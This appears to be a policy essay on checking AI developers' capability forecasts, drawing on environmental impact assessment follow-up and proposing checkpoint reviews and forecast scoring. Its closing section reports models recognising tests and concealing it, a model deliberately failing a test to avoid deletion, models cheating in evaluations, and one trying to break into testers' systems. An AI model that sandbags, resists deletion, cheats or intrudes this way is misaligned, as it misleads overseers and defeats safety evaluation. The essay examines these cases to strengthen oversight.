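Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The social ties matter less when an evaluator reruns a calculation than when it judges overall risk, because another team with the same data can check the calculation. But the lack of independent authority is a serious problem for any check before training, because a company could start training before the reviewers finished or refuse to show them its small runs.

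A regulator would need a legal right to the forecast, the small runs and the post-training plan before the run starts. It should see them unredacted, even if the public does not, and be able to delay the run for a short, fixed period if the developer withholds something. It should also choose the reviewers. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans to propose, by December 15, 2026, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators.

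A shared reviewer could also combine forecast errors from several companies, giving the regulator a longer record than any one developer has. This has some precedent, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Trade secrets and security

A company may reasonably object to sharing this information. Belfield notes that competitors could learn about a company's costs and release plans from its expected compute, training dates and capability. Sharing technical details could also help them build more capable models sooner, which could increase the danger the rule is supposed to reduce.

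Cotra argues that publishing evidence lets outside scientists judge whether the evaluators did a good job, and lets companies learn from one another's safety work. As a compromise between secrecy and publication, the developer could give the regulator everything before the run, publish a hash at the same time, and publish the forecast itself when it releases the model. The small runs could stay confidential for longer, since they reveal more about how to build a model.

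Reviewers would also become a target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and, in May, tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A regulator that held every leading developer's training plans would be a much more valuable target, so reviewers would be safer working on the developer's own secure machines and taking away only the forecast, the estimated error and their objections. Because the developer would control those machines, reviewers would need to bring their own code for the fit and retrain a few of the small runs to check them.

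## Monitoring during training and after release

A forecast can pass every check before training and still be wrong. To find out whether it is, someone has to test the model during and after training and compare its scores with the forecast. Many governments now require similar follow-up for construction projects, but companies and officials often do it badly or not at all.

Follow-up to an environmental impact assessment (EIA) consists of monitoring, evaluation, response and reporting. Morrison-Saunders, Arts and Mottee explain in *Formalizing revised EIA follow-up best practice principles* that monitoring should begin before the project does, and that evaluation may compare the results with standards as well as predictions.

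### What the law requires

Canadian law requires a check on the forecasts in impact assessments. Under the Government of Canada's *Impact Assessment Act* (2019), the conditions the environment minister sets for a project must include a follow-up program for "verifying the accuracy of the impact assessment" and finding out whether measures to reduce harm worked. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Post-decision Phase Activities*, the monitoring covers effects that were uncertain beforehand and should also help improve later assessments.

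If a project causes more harm than predicted, the minister may add or tighten conditions after inviting public comment. The act doesn't let the minister use this power to reverse the decision to approve the project.

Since a 2014 amendment, the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) has required member states to ensure that project developers carry out the harm-reducing measures they promised, and to set procedures for "the monitoring of significant adverse effects on the environment". Monitoring must be proportionate to the project's size and effects. According to the European Union, one purpose is to find unforeseen serious effects so that they can be corrected. The monitoring article doesn't require a comparison of the results with the predictions. A similar rule for AI might uncover a dangerous model without showing whether its developer could forecast accurately.

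Follow-up seems to be planned more often when the law requires it. For *Follow-up programs*, MacKay, James and colleagues (2024) searched the approval documents of 45 projects in British Columbia and Nunavut for key words. All 45 mentioned monitoring, but only 60 percent mentioned follow-up. The share was 88 percent for projects approved under both federal and provincial law and 30 percent for those approved under British Columbia's law alone, which doesn't require follow-up. The federal projects may also have been larger, and mentioning follow-up in a document doesn't prove that it was done.

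### Finnish roads and British power stations

Finnish law requires each impact statement to propose a follow-up program but doesn't specify its contents. By the end of 2007, Finland's road authority had 46 projects with an impact statement, and 43 of the statements proposed follow-up. Many of the roads were still only plans. Thirteen were at least partly open in 2008, and follow-up had begun at seven of these.

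These seven and an older pilot project all monitored the natural environment, but more than half did little to monitor social and economic effects. The results mostly agreed with the impact statements about whether an effect would be good or bad, which was often all the statements had predicted. The follow-up reports usually didn't compare the results with the predictions. One ecological program ended after six years when its funding ran out.

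In Britain, a team from Oxford Brookes University monitored how the Sizewell B nuclear power station affected local communities throughout its seven years of construction, which ended in 1995. Planners used the data to forecast the effects of later nuclear stations, but by 2020 the evidence was 25 years old.

The next station, Hinkley Point C, began main construction in 2016. The team spent about nine months comparing the first two and a half years of construction with the predictions, and counted a figure as accurate if it was within 10 percent. The forecasts for jobs and traffic did well, although nobody had expected workers to leave their cars in nearby villages. More workers than predicted rented private homes, and more of them lived in the town of Bridgwater. The team couldn't judge the housing forecast properly because the developer had predicted housing only for the peak of construction,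 which hadn't been reached. If an AI developer forecasts only the finished model's score, nobody can check during training whether the model is on course.

The team found too little public information to reach a verdict on environmental health or the natural environment. No group was responsible for monitoring either, and the developer agreed to set one up after the team pointed this out.

### Why follow-up fails

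*Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, by Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues, reports frequent criticism that formal follow-up of individual projects is neglected or poorly developed. Academics have audited many projects, but they did so for their own research and outside the official process.

Some projects lack a proper baseline. Measuring how much an environment varies naturally takes several seasons or years, yet most of the biological and physical predictions for the Ekati diamond mine in northern Canada relied on a single field season (Noble and Storey, 2004, *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA*). The AI equivalent of a baseline is the previous model's score on the same version of the test with the same tools.

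Others collect plenty of data that can't be compared. Two decades of monitoring at the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan produced about 7,000 samples of air, water, sediment, plants and fish. A review panel found few comparable data on fish, because the testing procedure had changed three times in the 1980s and two later years of results had failed quality control. In 1986 nobody could find the vegetation plots from 1979. AI testers could easily create the same problem as the changes in fish testing if they replace an old benchmark with a new one between models, so they should run both on at least one model.

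For the Hibernia oil platform off Newfoundland, auditors had 86 testable predictions about jobs, housing and other social effects, but adequate data for only eight. Nobody had monitored 67 of the predictions, and the data for the other 11 were inadequate.

Even good monitoring data may change nothing if nobody has to act on them. In Finland, six of the eight official reviews of the road projects' statements didn't mention follow-up. Companies may also keep the results to themselves. MacKay and colleagues point out that Canadian developers don't always have to publish their monitoring results, so other assessors can't learn from them.

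Noble and Storey conclude that checking the accuracy of environmental predictions may not be worth the trouble. They found little evidence that it had improved prediction methods, and would rather check whether a project met its environmental objectives. This makes sense for a dam, because people want healthy fish regardless of what was predicted. But a regulator that exempts training runs with low forecasts has to check accuracy, because it needs to know how often such forecasts are wrong. It should also check whether safeguards work, since they can fail even when the forecast is accurate.

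### Checkpoints during a training run

The Hinkley Point team recommended three levels of response for future construction projects. The lowest gives early warning, the next requires action before an effect reaches its limit, and the highest sets off a plan agreed in advance. No AI law has an equivalent for capability forecasts, but a regulator could adapt the idea as follows:

1. Before the run, the developer forecasts the model's score at several checkpoints, such as a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through and at the end of pre-training, as well as after post-training.
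2. At each checkpoint, testers take a copy of the model, give it a short, standard course of post-training and run the test.
3. The regulator updates the final forecast from the result, using a formula agreed before the run.
4. If the score is two standard deviations or more from the checkpoint forecast, in either direction, the developer must file a new forecast and explain the error.
5. If the score is three standard deviations or more above it, the run pauses until the regulator has reviewed it.

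Suppose a rule sets a capability threshold of 50 on a hacking test, and the developer forecasts a final score of 40 with a standard deviation (*σ*) of 6 and no known bias. Under this forecast, the model has a 4.8 percent chance of reaching the threshold, so a regulator that accepts 5 percent exempts the run from tighter security. At the halfway checkpoint, the developer expects a score of 16 with a *σ* of 3. Chance alone would produce a *σ* of about 2, because the test has only 300 exercises.

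The model scores 22. To update the forecast, the regulator needs to know how closely errors at the halfway point have matched errors at the end of earlier runs. If their correlation is 0.6 and both follow a normal curve, the new forecast is:

40 + 0.6 × (6 ÷ 3) × (22 − 16) = 47.2

The checkpoint also reduces the uncertainty, and *σ* falls to:

6 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 4.8

The chance of reaching the threshold is now 28 percent. The developer loses its exemption and has to tighten security while the model is still half trained. Other scores would have led to other responses:

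| Halfway score | Updated forecast | Chance of reaching 50 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.0 | 2% | Exemption stands |
| 19 | 43.6 | 9% | Exemption ends |
| 22 | 47.2 | 28% | Exemption ends; developer files a new forecast |
| 25 | 50.8 | 57% | Run pauses for review |

A score of 19 is an ordinary result, only one standard deviation above what was predicted, but it is enough to end the exemption because the original forecast was so close to the cutoff. The regulator should therefore update the forecast at every checkpoint instead of waiting for a large surprise. A large surprise suggests that the forecasting method is wrong, in which case the formula can't be trusted either.

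The correlation would be hard to estimate from a few earlier runs. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.6, a score of 22 would give a 13 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and the exemption would still end.

False alarms would be fairly rare if the developer's forecasts were sound. With four checkpoints during pre-training, at most about 9 percent of runs would ever score two or more standard deviations above forecast, and about half a percent would score three or more above. But if a run uses 50,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, pausing it costs $3 million a day unless the developer has other work for the chips. The law should therefore set a time limit for the review.

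Checkpoints would discourage developers from filing low forecasts to escape a rule, because a low forecast would make their run more likely to be paused. But the risk of a pause would also give developers a reason to test the checkpoints half-heartedly. Outsiders should therefore run the tests, perhaps with the kind of access embedded assessors have at Anthropic and OpenAI.

A low score at an early checkpoint isn't much reassurance, because a forecast that is too high early on can be too low later. Hibernia's employment forecast was about three times too high in the project's first year, then 44 percent too low in the peak year, when 4,019 people worked there instead of the predicted 2,265. Pausing a run stops the model from improving, but a thief could still copy the weights, so the developer should secure them before the review begins.

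### Tests after post-training and release

Post-training can add a lot of capability, so the regulator should require a full test after it, using the elicitation described in the original forecast. If the model in the example scores 46, it is below the threshold, but the original forecast was 6 points too low.

Six months after release, the model scores 54 with the same weights because people have written better tools for it. The regulator should treat the model as having crossed the threshold, but it should still grade the forecast against the score of 46, because that test used the date and elicitation the developer had specified. It should record the other 8 points separately, as data on how much scores rise after release. If it combined the two, it would attribute an improvement in tools to an error in the scaling law, and it wouldn't know which part of the next forecast to correct.

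The British government's AI Security Institute already tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, but it can't take back weights it has published. Before a developer publishes weights, the regulator would therefore have to allow for later gains by adding the 8 points (or whatever the record shows) to the model's score.

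### Scoring the forecasts

Three simple measures show most of what a regulator needs to know about a developer's forecasting record. Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside the forecast ranges. Average bias is the mean of the errors, counting a result above the forecast as positive. The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each run, the regulator takes the forecast chance of reaching the threshold, subtracts it from 1 if the model reached the threshold or from 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

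Here is an invented record of five runs, starting with the one above:

| Run | Forecast | 80% range | Result | Error | Chance given of reaching 50 | Reached 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32–48 | 46 | +6 | 5% | No |
| B | 45 | 37–53 | 52 | +7 | 20% | Yes |
| C | 52 | 44–60 | 49 | −3 | 63% | No |
| D | 38 | 30–46 | 49 | +11 | 2% | No |
| E | 55 | 47–63 | 59 | +4 | 80% | Yes |

Four of the five results are inside their ranges, so coverage is 80 percent, exactly as it should be. The forecasts are nevertheless too low by an average of 5 points. The Brier score is:

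(0.05² + 0.80² + 0.63² + 0.02² + 0.20²) ÷ 5 = 0.22

Someone who knew only that two of the five models would reach the threshold, and gave each a 40 percent chance, would have scored 0.24. The developer scored barely better, mostly because it gave Run B only a 20 percent chance.

A developer could get perfect coverage by giving a range of 0 to 100 every time, so the regulator should also record how wide the ranges are. The Brier score is harder to cheat. A developer that believes the chance is 20 percent can expect a score of 0.16 if it reports 20 percent, and a worse score of 0.19 if it reports 2 percent. But the difference is small, and an exemption might be worth far more to the developer than a good score.

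The record can then set the next safety margin. The errors in the table have a standard deviation of 5.1 around their average. With the margin formula, the wider t-distribution for short records and an accepted risk of 5 percent, the highest forecast that qualifies for an exemption is:

50 − 5 − 12 = 33

The 5 corrects the bias, and the 12 is the safety margin. Run A got its exemption with a forecast of 40 because the regulator had assumed a *σ* of 6 and no bias. With these results, the same forecast would no longer qualify. If 20 forecasts from several developers had the same bias and spread, the cutoff would be about 36, so developers with similar errors would gain by pooling their records.

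The regulator could publish the errors without the forecasts. Other forecasters can learn from an entry such as "6 points too low on a hacking test, inside the 80 percent range," which reveals little about the model or how its developer trained it.

### How few runs there are

With only five forecasts, the true bias of the developer in the table could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to +11 points, so its forecasts might not be systematically too low.

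The whole industry produces few cases to learn from. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The number of large training runs is probably smaller, because developers can make several systems from one pre-trained model. Even with 30 independent forecasts, a developer whose ranges were perfectly calibrated could easily find that anywhere from 66 to 94 percent of outcomes fell within them.

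Forecasting many scores for each run would help less than the number of scores suggests, because a run that benefits from unusually good data will probably beat its forecast on several tests at once. If the errors on ten tests have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten forecasts provide about as much information on average bias as two with independent errors.

### When a model can recognize a test

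All of this assumes that the test measures what the model can do. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

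Follow-up is particularly difficult because models can often tell when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, recognized 80 percent of evaluations as tests, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 mentioned this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A tester who looked only for such remarks would therefore have missed most cases of awareness. Apollo Research expects this awareness to become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

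The concern that models recognize tests is mostly about tests of behavior, in which a model may act better than it would in ordinary use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Awareness doesn't necessarily lower a capability score, but IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. If a model did this on a hacking test, a forecast that was far too low would look accurate.

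Scores can also overstate a model's ability if it finds the answers by cheating. The AI Security Institute has caught models cheating in its evaluations, and treats its counts of cheating attempts as minimums because its monitor may miss some. In one hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

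Errors in the measured outcome make the forecasting record less reliable. If the forecast and the test each have an independent error with a *σ* of 5, the differences between them will have a *σ* of about 7, and the regulator can't tell from those differences how much of the error comes from the forecast. Hidden ability is worse, because it biases the record. If one model in five conceals 15 points, the measured bias will be 3 points too low on average, and the regulator will set the next cutoff too high.

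The forecast can help reveal that a model is hiding its ability. A developer makes the forecast from small models, which are less likely to recognize a test or hide what they can do. If the forecast is 48 and the finished model scores 30, the forecasting method may have failed, or the model may be hiding some of its ability. Testers could fine-tune a copy on other exercises with worked solutions and test it again. A jump to 47 after a little training would suggest that the model already had most of the ability. If the testers can't tell which score is right, the regulator should record the result as 30 to 47 and require the precautions for a model that scores 47.
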